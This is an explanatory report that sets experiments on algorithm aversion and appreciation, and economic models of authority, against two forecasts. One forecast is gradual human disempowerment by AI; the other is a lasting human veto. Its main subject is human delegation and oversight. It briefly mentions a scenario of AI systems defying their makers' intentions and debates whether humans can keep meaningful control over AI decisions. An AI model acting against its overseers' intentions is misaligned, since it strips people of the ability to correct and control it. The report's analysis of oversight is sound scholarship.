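# Algorithm Aversion and Appreciation as Evidence on How Fast People Cede Decisions to AI

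## What it means to cede a decision to an algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have measured both, using tasks that range from guessing a stranger's weight to hiring staff. "Algorithm" here means any formal procedure that turns data into a judgment or decision, such as a regression formula, a scoring sheet, a language model or an AI agent that acts by itself.

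Some writers on AI expect gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers, without a sudden seizure of control. Others expect people to keep a lasting veto over the decisions that matter. The two camps disagree about how readily people cede decisions. The experiments bear on this disagreement, but they measure that readiness only roughly, because ceding a decision has stages and an experiment usually observes one of them.

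### One manager, one hiring algorithm

A manager who fills forty posts a year could cede her decisions in stages to a program that scores applicants from 0 to 100. At first she consults the program. She reads the files and forms a view, then looks at the score and perhaps changes her mind. Next, the company makes the score the default, so that applicants above 70 go to interview unless she intervenes. Then it requires a written reason whenever she departs from the recommendation. Later she sees only the applicants the program flags as unusual, and the program decides the rest. Finally, nobody in the firm can override the program's choice.

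A person can cede more decisions to an AI agent without any change in the software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by holding an agent's model, tools and task fixed and varying only the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

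Engineers drew up scales of automation long before there were AI agents. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) gives a version of the scale he helped to devise in the 1970s for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the fifth level, the computer carries out a recommendation if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto the recommendation before carrying it out. If a busy manager does nothing, the decision is therefore blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

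| Stage | What the manager still does | Studies that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Decides every case, with the score as advice | Experiments on taking advice |
| Default | Lets the score stand or departs from it | Field studies of overrides; experiments on catching errors |
| Override with a reason | Departs from the score and justifies it | Field studies of overrides; experiments on blame |
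| Exceptions only | Handles the cases the program flags | Experiments on monitoring automation; usage records of AI agents |
| No override | Nothing | Delegation experiments, for one session; case histories of withdrawn vetoes |

Researchers score the consultation stage with the *weight of advice*, which measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice. If the manager first rates an applicant 60, sees the program's 80 and settles on 70, she has moved half the way and the weight is 0.5. If she would have moved only 0.3 of the way for a colleague, she shows algorithm appreciation. If the program is also so much more accurate than she is that she would have done better to move nearly the whole way, she shows algorithm aversion too. She can show both at once because appreciation compares her responses to two sources of advice, while aversion compares her choice with what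 accuracy would justify. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent economic experiments, cites a 2015 paper for aversion and a 2019 paper for appreciation, and treats both as patterns that depend on the setting.

In delegation experiments, by contrast, a participant chooses whether to make a batch of forecasts herself or let the algorithm make them, and her pay usually depends on their accuracy. Choosing the algorithm moves her directly from the first stage in the table to the last. But unlike the manager in the last stage, she gets her authority back when the session ends.

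Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on human-machine interaction and used the division of authority between the two to explain why some studies find aversion and others appreciation. People seem willing to rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too willing, but averse to giving up the decision altogether. Chugunova and Sele note that this pattern rests on relatively few studies. The comparison is also confounded, because participants in the best-known delegation experiment could watch the algorithm make mistakes, while those in the best-known advice experiment knew nothing of its record. If the pattern holds, though, people resist mainly near the last stage, and a company that hands over decisions one stage at a time may meet little resistance before then.

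Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to ladders of this kind because scales like Sheridan's assume that more automation means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that designers can increase both, and gives the example of a surgical robot that automates a great deal and lets the surgeon make finer cuts. The objection is fair, and it means that a firm's stage depends on whether the manager can still change the outcome, not on how much of the work is automated.

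### Having a veto and being able to use it

A *formal veto* is the recognized right to stop or reverse an algorithm's decision. An *effective veto* is a formal veto whose holder has the time, information, skill and incentive to use it when it matters. A manager who sees two hundred recommendations in an afternoon, and must write a paragraph for each one she rejects, has a formal veto but probably not an effective one. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about the approver role they describe, in which bored users may approve whatever the agent proposes.

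The usual symptom is *over-reliance*, in which a person follows the algorithm when it is wrong and she could have known better. So a manager who follows a good program into an error that nobody could have foreseen has not over-relied on it.

In hiring, people can hold a formal veto over an algorithm's decisions without having much real influence on them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. UK law requires extra safeguards for significant decisions that are "solely" automated, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains as decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, many of the employers were probably making such decisions. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making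 in recruitment* (2026) notes that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. The employers were volunteers and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding cannot be used to estimate how common this is across the economy. It does show that a firm can reach a late stage of handover while its own managers believe they are at an early one.

### Meehl and the experts who would not use the formula

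Research on whether people should defer to formulas is older than the electronic computer. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted the favourable ones to predict whether the man would succeed on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996) recount the comparison in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

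In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert combines the facts mentally, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. He found about twenty studies, and the formula was at least as accurate as the expert in essentially all of them. By 1996, Grove and Meehl could count 136. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of these, about as accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in 8, where a clear difference was on the order of 60% correct against 50%. In most of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula.

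Formulas can predict better than experts largely because people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychosis from neurosis using personality-test profiles, then fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the actual diagnosis better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's rules the same way each time. Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that the weights hardly matter, since formulas that weight every factor equally still beat clinical intuition.

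The setup of Meehl's contests is a deeper reason for the result, and it also limits where the result applies. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that the contests have a small set of possible outcomes, use machine-readable data, and score both sides on their average. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants with identical files quit within a year, and a forecaster must assign them all the same probability *p* of quitting, scored by squared error. The average error is 0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.3, the past rate. So a table of past rates wins almost by definition, as long as the future resembles the past. Meehl thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. But his result applies to a growing range of decisions, since language models can now read case notes that once only a clinician could.

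Meehl's example of when to override a formula was a professor whom the statistics give an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but who has just broken a leg. Experts often say that their own overrides are broken-leg cases. Grove and Meehl reply that expert and formula are right equally often where they agree, so if experts were usually right where they disagree, they would beat the formula overall. They don't beat it, so their overrides must tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl add that a few excellent overrides could be hidden among many careless ones, and they knew of no study that had separated the two.

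Almost seventy years after Burgess, most practitioners still relied on their own judgment. Grove and Meehl suspected that practitioners feared for their jobs, wanted to protect their professional self-image, were attached to their theories, felt that a formula dehumanizes the patient, and generally disliked being outdone by a machine. They put most of the blame on poor scientific training. Later evidence only partly supports them. In hiring experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, which Irlenbusch reviews, explaining how an algorithm weighed applicants did not make managers more willing to accept it. Feedback about the managers' own mistakes did make them more willing to delegate, apparently because they had been unaware of those mistakes.

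Among clinicians and parole boards, superior accuracy alone shifted decisions to algorithms slowly, over generations. Life insurance was an exception, which Grove and Meehl mention in passing. An insurer's physician examines the applicant and makes a recommendation, but if it conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the actuarial finding.

### Users and adopters

The insurer's physician is a *user*, someone who works with the algorithm. The company is the *adopter*, which decides whether to use the algorithm and what the user may override. Sometimes one person is both, as when a doctor in private practice buys a diagnostic tool. In the hiring example they are different people, and the adopter ordered every step after the first.

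Workers and their employers can have sharply different interests in whether a formula takes over a decision. Grove and Meehl illustrate the fear of unemployment with twenty social workers who write reports for judges and learn that two of them, with a statistician, could do the job as well. The other eighteen have a reason to resist the formula, while whoever pays the twenty salaries has a reason to buy it.

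Most experiments test whether a user takes advice or hands over a task when the choice is hers. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, treat an agent's level of autonomy as a decision for its developer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five user roles to help organizations classify the agents they build for themselves by risk. An organization that does this settles the user's role before she uses the agent. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO's draft guidance does not count designing a system as human involvement in a decision, because design happens before any real case arises and so cannot directly influence a specific outcome.

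User aversion may even speed up a handover. Irlenbusch describes a study of teacher screening in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues, in which full automation outperformed human evaluators with AI assistance because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and reverted to their own idiosyncratic grading. A psychologist could call this algorithm aversion, but a ministry that wants better teachers could take it as a reason to remove the evaluators. User resistance could therefore delay the last stage or bring it about, depending on the adopter, and an experiment that offers a choice only to users cannot show which will happen.

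### How large, and how fast

Researchers often report a preference for humans or algorithms as an *effect size*, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual values vary. Suppose one route to work takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 32, both with a day-to-day standard deviation of 10 minutes. Then *d* is 0.2. A commuter would barely notice the difference, because on two randomly chosen days, one for each route, the slower route takes longer only about 56% of the time. If the slower route averaged 38 minutes, *d* would be 0.8 and that route would take longer about 71% of the time. In this report, a negative *d* means that people preferred the human to the algorithm.

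An effect size measures how strongly people favor or resist algorithms, but not how many decisions they cede to them, let alone how quickly. "How fast" can mean three things, which don't necessarily change together.

One is the change in attitudes, meaning whether the manager trusts the program more this year than last. Repeated surveys and experiments can track that. Another is the change in the share of decisions that the algorithm makes. If the company switches to exceptions only in June, that share may rise from zero to 90% in a day while the manager's opinion of the program doesn't change. Among the employers that spoke to the ICO, the share had apparently risen without their noticing, so a survey of their beliefs would have missed it.

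The last is the loss of the ability to take decisions back, and the company's written policy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Sheridan observes that people who must retake control from an automated system need time to work out what has gone wrong, in some cases much longer than its designers expect. He is writing about pilots and air traffic controllers, for whom the delay is seconds or minutes. In an office it could be years, if the staff who knew how to judge applicants have left and nobody has trained others. Recht warns that practitioners who defer to mechanical rules for too long lose their expertise, and that the rules themselves go out of date as the population changes. Medical risk scores, for example, may stay in use for decades although they stop working within years. A firm could therefore need its staff's judgment again after they have lost it.

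These three changes also reverse at different speeds. One embarrassing error can undo a year's growth in trust, and a memo can cut the algorithm's share of decisions to zero, provided that someone can still do the work. Rebuilding lost skill takes as long as training people. Gradual disempowerment depends above all on how quickly people lose and regain skill, which researchers cannot observe in a one-hour experiment. The direct test would be to switch the program off for a month and see whether the manager can still fill her posts.

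## The arguments for gradual disempowerment and for a lasting human veto

If a firm switched off its hiring program and found that its manager could no longer judge applicants, it could still recruit someone who had kept the skill elsewhere. Writers who expect gradual disempowerment think that eventually nobody would have the skill. Those who expect a lasting human veto think firms will keep enough control to avoid this, because losing control would cost them money long before the loss became irreversible.

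### How people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions are influenced more, though less visibly, by their need for human work. Economies, states and cultures cannot function without it, and about 60% of US GDP pays for labor. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. A government that lives on oil revenue instead has less need to listen to its citizens.

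AI could remove the need for people in the economy, government and culture. The loom and the calculator each took over one kind of task and left people to do harder ones, but AI may in time replace people in almost all mental work. Wages would then fall, and people could buy less. Governments would get their revenue from taxes on AI profits and could police protests with machines that never refuse an order. Machines could also write songs, give advice and keep people company, so culture would depend less on what is good for the people who share it.

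Competition would make it hard to refuse to hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, and firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. States face the same pressure from rival states. People may also stop acquiring a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, so human judgment could decline before AI is ready to replace it.

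Losses in one domain would then spread to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for lighter rules and persuading the public. A remedy such as state support for people who no longer earn wages can also move the problem from the economy to politics, because those people would depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Research on algorithm aversion can test only the premises that depend on human willingness. These are that adopters will choose to hand over decisions that AI makes better, that users will go along with it, and that citizens will fail to organize against it in time. Whether institutions serve people because they need them is a question for historians, and whether AI can do nearly all mental work is a question for engineers. The competition premise could hold without willing adopters if reluctant firms shrink.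 Experiments showing that managers hate to give up control would then not matter much, and the relevant evidence would be data on how firms grow.

Later versions of the argument describe what happens inside an organization. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time, they get worse at exercising it, until people still have votes and official authority but lack the expertise to contest AI systems' decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If so, managers would at first lose ground to colleagues who rely more on AI, rather than being replaced by it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) stresses that many of these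 delegations are rational for whoever makes them, so the process can happen without anyone making a mistake.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover does not qualify. To confirm the forecast, evidence would have to show both that people were delegating more and more decisions to AI and that taking those decisions back was becoming harder.

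### The case that people keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the arguments for these two claims barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

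Their argument about speed is that inventions take time to come into use, because someone must turn a new method into a product and people must then reorganize their work around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. There was a similar gap between invention and use for AI in 2024. About 40% of US adults used generative AI that August, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures predate most of today's AI agents, so they are weak evidence about the present.

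Adoption is even slower where errors can do serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 ways organizations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as predictions of criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression.

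They rightly take this as evidence that AI spreads slowly. But it is also evidence that people are ceding decisions, because these applications have proliferated and an agency can cede a decision to an old formula as thoroughly as to a language model.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep a lasting veto over the AI system as a whole rather than over each decision. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think case-by-case review gives up most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer either starts approving decisions without really checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. People would instead audit the system, limit what it can access, monitor it for odd behavior and install automatic cut-outs. The hiring manager would no longer read most of the files, but she would set the criteria, check samples of decisions and suspend the program when its choices looked wrong. Narayanan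 and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control, just as many factory workers now run machines instead of making things by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will pay to control AI mainly out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Where firms can push the cost of accidents onto others, regulation can stop them from competing by cutting corners, as it has in industries from meatpacking to aviation. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which deployed more aggressively and lost its license. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm. Hiring seems closer to social media than to driving, because there is no visible accident when a program rejects an applicant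 who would have done well.

An accurate agent may still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a newer paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, who want developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind. A firm that dismisses its reviewers needs to know when the agent will fail, and it cannot learn that from an average score.

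Radiology is a popular example of slow replacement. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet according to Prospect (2025) it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. This is good evidence against rapid job losses, but it doesn't show whether radiologists have kept their authority over decisions, because a hospital could employ more radiologists while each of them defers to the models more often.

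The case for a lasting human veto also depends on people knowing enough to judge what AI systems do. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast of imminent superintelligence, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think they are near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that trained teams with simple software can get almost everything out of the available data, and that raw computing speed is decisive in chess but not in forecasting. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, the people who supervise an AI system may be unable to tell a bad decision from a good one they don't understand.

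*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. This objection seems right, because slow diffusion gives people time to build controls but doesn't ensure that those controls last.

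### Replies to the disempowerment argument

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity would therefore lose its economic power. If AI systems do the work and don't own property, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn income, governments can tax it. Power would then be concentrated among a few people. The reply also questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. It guesses that everyone losing power while AI systems do what their makers intend is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that defy their makers' intentions.

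If this is right, the human veto lasts, but most people don't hold it. The hiring manager loses her say whether or not the veto lasts, and a test of her willingness to delegate would give the same result in both cases.

The reply also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably served their interests might give them more of what they want than deciding for themselves would. The reply also argues that people have time to respond to a gradual problem as it emerges. But its author then tries to construct the best version of the disempowerment argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. People who profit from handing over resources adopt beliefs that justify it and choose AI systems that play down the risks. The argument is therefore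 stronger if incentives change attitudes, and researchers can study whether they do.

*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the original paper's co-authors, answers some of these objections. It argues that critics often rely on the state to fix the economy, on culture to fix the state, and on markets or governments to fix culture, although all three would come to need people less at the same time. The co-author also doubts that future AI will solve the problem by serving people faithfully, because the companies and governments that build it may not design it to serve individual citizens.

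In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes disempowerment worse, and leave out social forces that could slow or reverse it, such as political movements, open conflict and reactance (the urge to resist threats to one's freedom). The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss rules that require human oversight. They call such rules stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. But this assumes that the incentive to evade is stronger than the social forces opposing it, and Jedlička is right that this assumption needs evidence.

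### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how someone can keep the right to make a decision while losing control of it. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide *formal authority* and actual control over decisions *real authority*. In their model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate. But if he is much better informed than she is and wants roughly what she wants, she does best to approve his proposal, since she might otherwise pick something worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps all the formal authority.

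A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could happen to the hiring manager. Suppose she gains 1 from hiring the right applicant and nothing from hiring a wrong one. The program finds someone to recommend with probability *e*, and its choice is right for her with probability *α*. She can also investigate and identify the right applicant herself with probability *E*, which takes time and effort worth *E*²/2 to her. If she succeeds, she hires that applicant. If not, she approves whatever the program recommends. Her expected gain, minus that effort, is *E* + (1 − *E*)*αe* − *E*²/2, which is highest when *E* = 1 − *αe*. She therefore investigates less when the program is more likely to recommend the right applicant, which it does with probability *αe*.

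If *α* is 0.9, 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong for her, perhaps because the program favors applicants who will stay for years and she needs someone inventive. If the program finds a candidate only half the time, her best choice of *E* is 0.55, and she overrules 55 of the 100 wrong recommendations. If it always finds one, her best choice is 0.1, and she overrules 10. The number of wrong recommendations she lets through doubles from 45 to 90, although the recommendations are no worse. She has still behaved sensibly, since her payoff has risen from about 0.6 to 0.9 because she fills more posts with the right people and spends less time doing it.

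Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency make a boss even more likely to rubber-stamp recommendations. A manager who has to check two hundred recommendations in an afternoon faces both.

The model also gives some support to the argument for a lasting human veto. Aghion and Tirole's boss gives away formal authority mainly because a subordinate works harder when she cannot overrule him. A hiring program performs no worse when a manager rejects its advice, so the firm gains no effort by abolishing her veto and may as well keep it on paper. An uninformed veto holder is also not always powerless. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one option would harm the boss. She can then withhold approval until her subordinate proves that he is not proposing that option. This works only if she can verify the proof, so a manager who knows less than the program needs evidence that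 she can check without matching its expertise.

A boss may also let her subordinate act without prior approval and keep the right to stop him afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Stopping him costs something, so she does it only when enough is at stake. If taking hiring back from the program costs $40,000, the firm will do so to avoid a loss of $100,000 but not one of $20,000. If the experienced staff then leave and the cost rises to $120,000, the firm will accept the $100,000 loss too, even though it still has the right to take hiring back.

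### How quickly competition could remove human discretion

Whether competition displaces firms that keep human discretion, and how quickly, depends on how much that discretion slows their growth. Suppose firms whose managers can overrule algorithms account for 90% of an industry's sales, and firms that have removed this discretion account for 10%. If the firms with discretion grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly, the ratio of their sales to the other group's starts at 9 and falls to 9*e*^(−0.05*t*) after *t* years, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. The two groups have equal sales after ln(9)/0.05 years, or about 44. With a gap of 20 points, this takes about 11 years.

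Even the smaller gap is large, because it has to recur every year. A firm that saves 5% once by dismissing its reviewers gets a one-time lead, then grows at the same rate as everyone else. Field studies of overrides measure the losses from discretion in particular decisions, not its effect on a whole firm's growth. The gap could also be negative, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect wherever poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

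Imitation makes the process much faster. If, in addition to the 5-point gap, 5% of the firms that still allow discretion (measured by sales) switch each year, their share of sales falls to 50% in about 9 years instead of 44. Regulation can slow the process. A rule that made every firm keep some human review, and so cut the gap to 1 point, would extend the 44 years to 220. Market power also slows it, because a firm without close rivals can pay for slower decisions out of its profits.

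On these numbers, competition alone works slowly unless the advantage is very large, so a fast handover depends mostly on imitation. But managers and boards choose whether to imitate a rival, and they may do it because the rival is doing better or only because they fear being left behind. Their willingness to adopt AI therefore matters even in an argument based on market forces.

### What the two forecasts predict

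Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Neither side predicts override rates, so the predictions below are drawn from their arguments.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Lasting human veto |
|---|---|---|
| Override rates | Fall, even where the algorithm is wrong | Fall in routine cases, while people still catch serious errors |
| Delegation | Spreads from routine to consequential decisions, as reluctant firms copy their rivals or shrink | Spreads over decades, most slowly where errors are costly, and retreats after failures |
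| Right to take decisions back | Survives on paper, but costs more to use each year | Firms and regulators use it, and people can still do the work |

Both camps can accept a falling override rate, so the overall rate does little to separate them. It is also a poor measure of who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules her subordinate, but warn that he may not propose what he expects her to reject. Similarly, a program that has learned from a manager's past rejections gives her less to reject, even though her preferences still shape the result. She may also save her vetoes for important cases. A better measure is how often people override the algorithm when it is wrong, which in the hiring example fell from 55 in 100 to 10 in 100.

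Evidence on delegation would better distinguish the forecasts if researchers recorded which decisions people hand over and what happens after something goes wrong. Suppose a hiring program turns out to have rejected good applicants for a year. The firm has used an effective veto if it suspends the program and has its managers fill the posts, but it has lost that veto if it keeps the program running because nobody else can do the work. The case is harder to classify if the firm buys another AI system to check the first. Narayanan and Kapoor count simpler AI systems that supervise more capable ones among the tools of human control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that human review will come to depend on yet more AI. The firm would have to find out whether its managers could still choose applicants with both systems switched off to settle which description fits.

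## Experiments on taking advice from algorithms

A manager has to decide whether to listen to a hiring program long before the firm loses the ability to take hiring back from it. Algorithm aversion became famous through experiments in which people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. The term "algorithm appreciation" comes from experiments on taking advice, and the two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest.

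### Choosing a forecaster after watching it make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, about each of several real former applicants. They then predicted each applicant's percentile among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and later career success. A statistical model also predicted the percentiles from the same facts.

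Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. A third group did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then made a single choice between using their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

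The model's forecasts were not very good, with a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, but they were much better than the participants' forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.16. Most people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, while most who had seen them chose their own forecasts. The test statistics imply that people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own picked the model about 40 percentage points less often than people who had not seen the model's. Yet about two thirds of those who had seen both had just seen the model beat them.

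The effect also appeared in a different task, but it was smaller. More than 1,400 online participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Watching both forecasters perform lowered the share who chose the model by about 15 percentage points. The drop was about 24 points in another study, where participants chose between the admissions model and a stranger's forecasts.

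Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Watching the model forecast lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one. But their measure of expected accuracy fits this explanation less well. Before seeing any forecasts, online participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17, when the true figures were 6 and 2. Participants with some experience expected about half as much of both the model and themselves. Most people who had equal confidence in the two forecasters also chose the human, so part of the aversion may be a habit of breaking ties in favor of people.

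### A small right to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people accept a flawed algorithm much more readily if they can change its forecasts slightly. They told participants that a model for predicting students' percentiles on a mathematics test was off by 17.5 points on average. Participants then chose between the model's forecasts and their own. Some could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, while others could change them within limits.

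| Right to change the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model, laboratory | Share choosing the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 points each | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 points each | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 points each | 76% | 71% |
| Any amount, for 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Among online participants, almost as many people chose to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 points as when they could adjust them by up to 10. Those with the 2-point limit adjusted forecasts by only 1.3 points on average.

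A 2-point change cannot correct much when the typical error is 17.5 points. Suppose a hiring program's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and applicants need a 70 to get an interview. A manager who may move any score by up to 2 points can change the outcome for about 4 applicants in 100. She cannot get an interview for a strong applicant who was wrongly scored at 40 because of a career break. She could if she were allowed to change half of the scores by any amount, which would be much closer to an effective veto. Laboratory participants were about as willing to accept the model when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 points as when they could overrule half of them. A firm could therefore get its managers to accept a program while leaving them very little control.

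A limited right to adjust a model's forecasts may also make people more willing to hand over the forecasting completely. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues set the rules for ten forecasts and then let 818 participants choose the rules for ten more. Of those who could change the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% left the second round entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the latter group made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so never learned how bad those would have been. In every group, more than half chose to keep some right to adjust.

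A firm would also have little reason to abolish such a right. In the second round, people who chose to adjust within 10 points had an average error of 17.9, about the same as the 18.2 for those who used the model alone. The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Participants chose their own rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if a tight limit doesn't reduce accuracy and leaves employees more satisfied, a firm can keep a nominal veto indefinitely. The limit would do harm when the forecaster knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, because it would prevent large adjustments that could improve the forecast.

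The wish for control over forecasts does not seem specific to algorithms. When participants could adjust forecasts by 5 points, the share willing to use another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41%, and the share willing to use the model's rose from 46% to 69%.

### How far people move toward advice

Researchers calculate the weight of advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

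If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 120, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. A participant who starts at 139 and ends at 142 gets a weight of 3, although she has hardly changed her estimate. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) follows the usual practice of counting values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0.

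Logg and colleagues gave all participants the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.30 when it seemed to come from people and 0.45 when it seemed to come from an algorithm, and the effect size was 0.42.

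Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21), and even when they predicted how one stranger would rate another as a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected the algorithm's advice to get 0.14 less weight than people's, when in fact it got more. This error is a reason to be careful with predictions about resistance to AI that rest on professional intuition.

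People can prefer algorithmic advice and still give it too little weight. If two sources make independent errors that average out to zero, the best weight for the advice is *V*/(*V* + *A*), where *V* is the average squared error of the participant's own guesses and *A* is that of the advice. For advice from one equally accurate person, the best weight is 0.5. An average of 314 people's guesses has *A* = *V*/314, so its best weight is 314/315, almost 1. When Logg and colleagues described advice in these two ways, participants gave a weight of 0.24 to the single person and 0.34 to the algorithm that drew on 314 people. A weight of 0.34 would be right for an adviser whose average squared error was about twice the participant's own. Participants thus showed appreciation by giving the algorithm more weight than the person, and aversion by giving it much less than the best weight.

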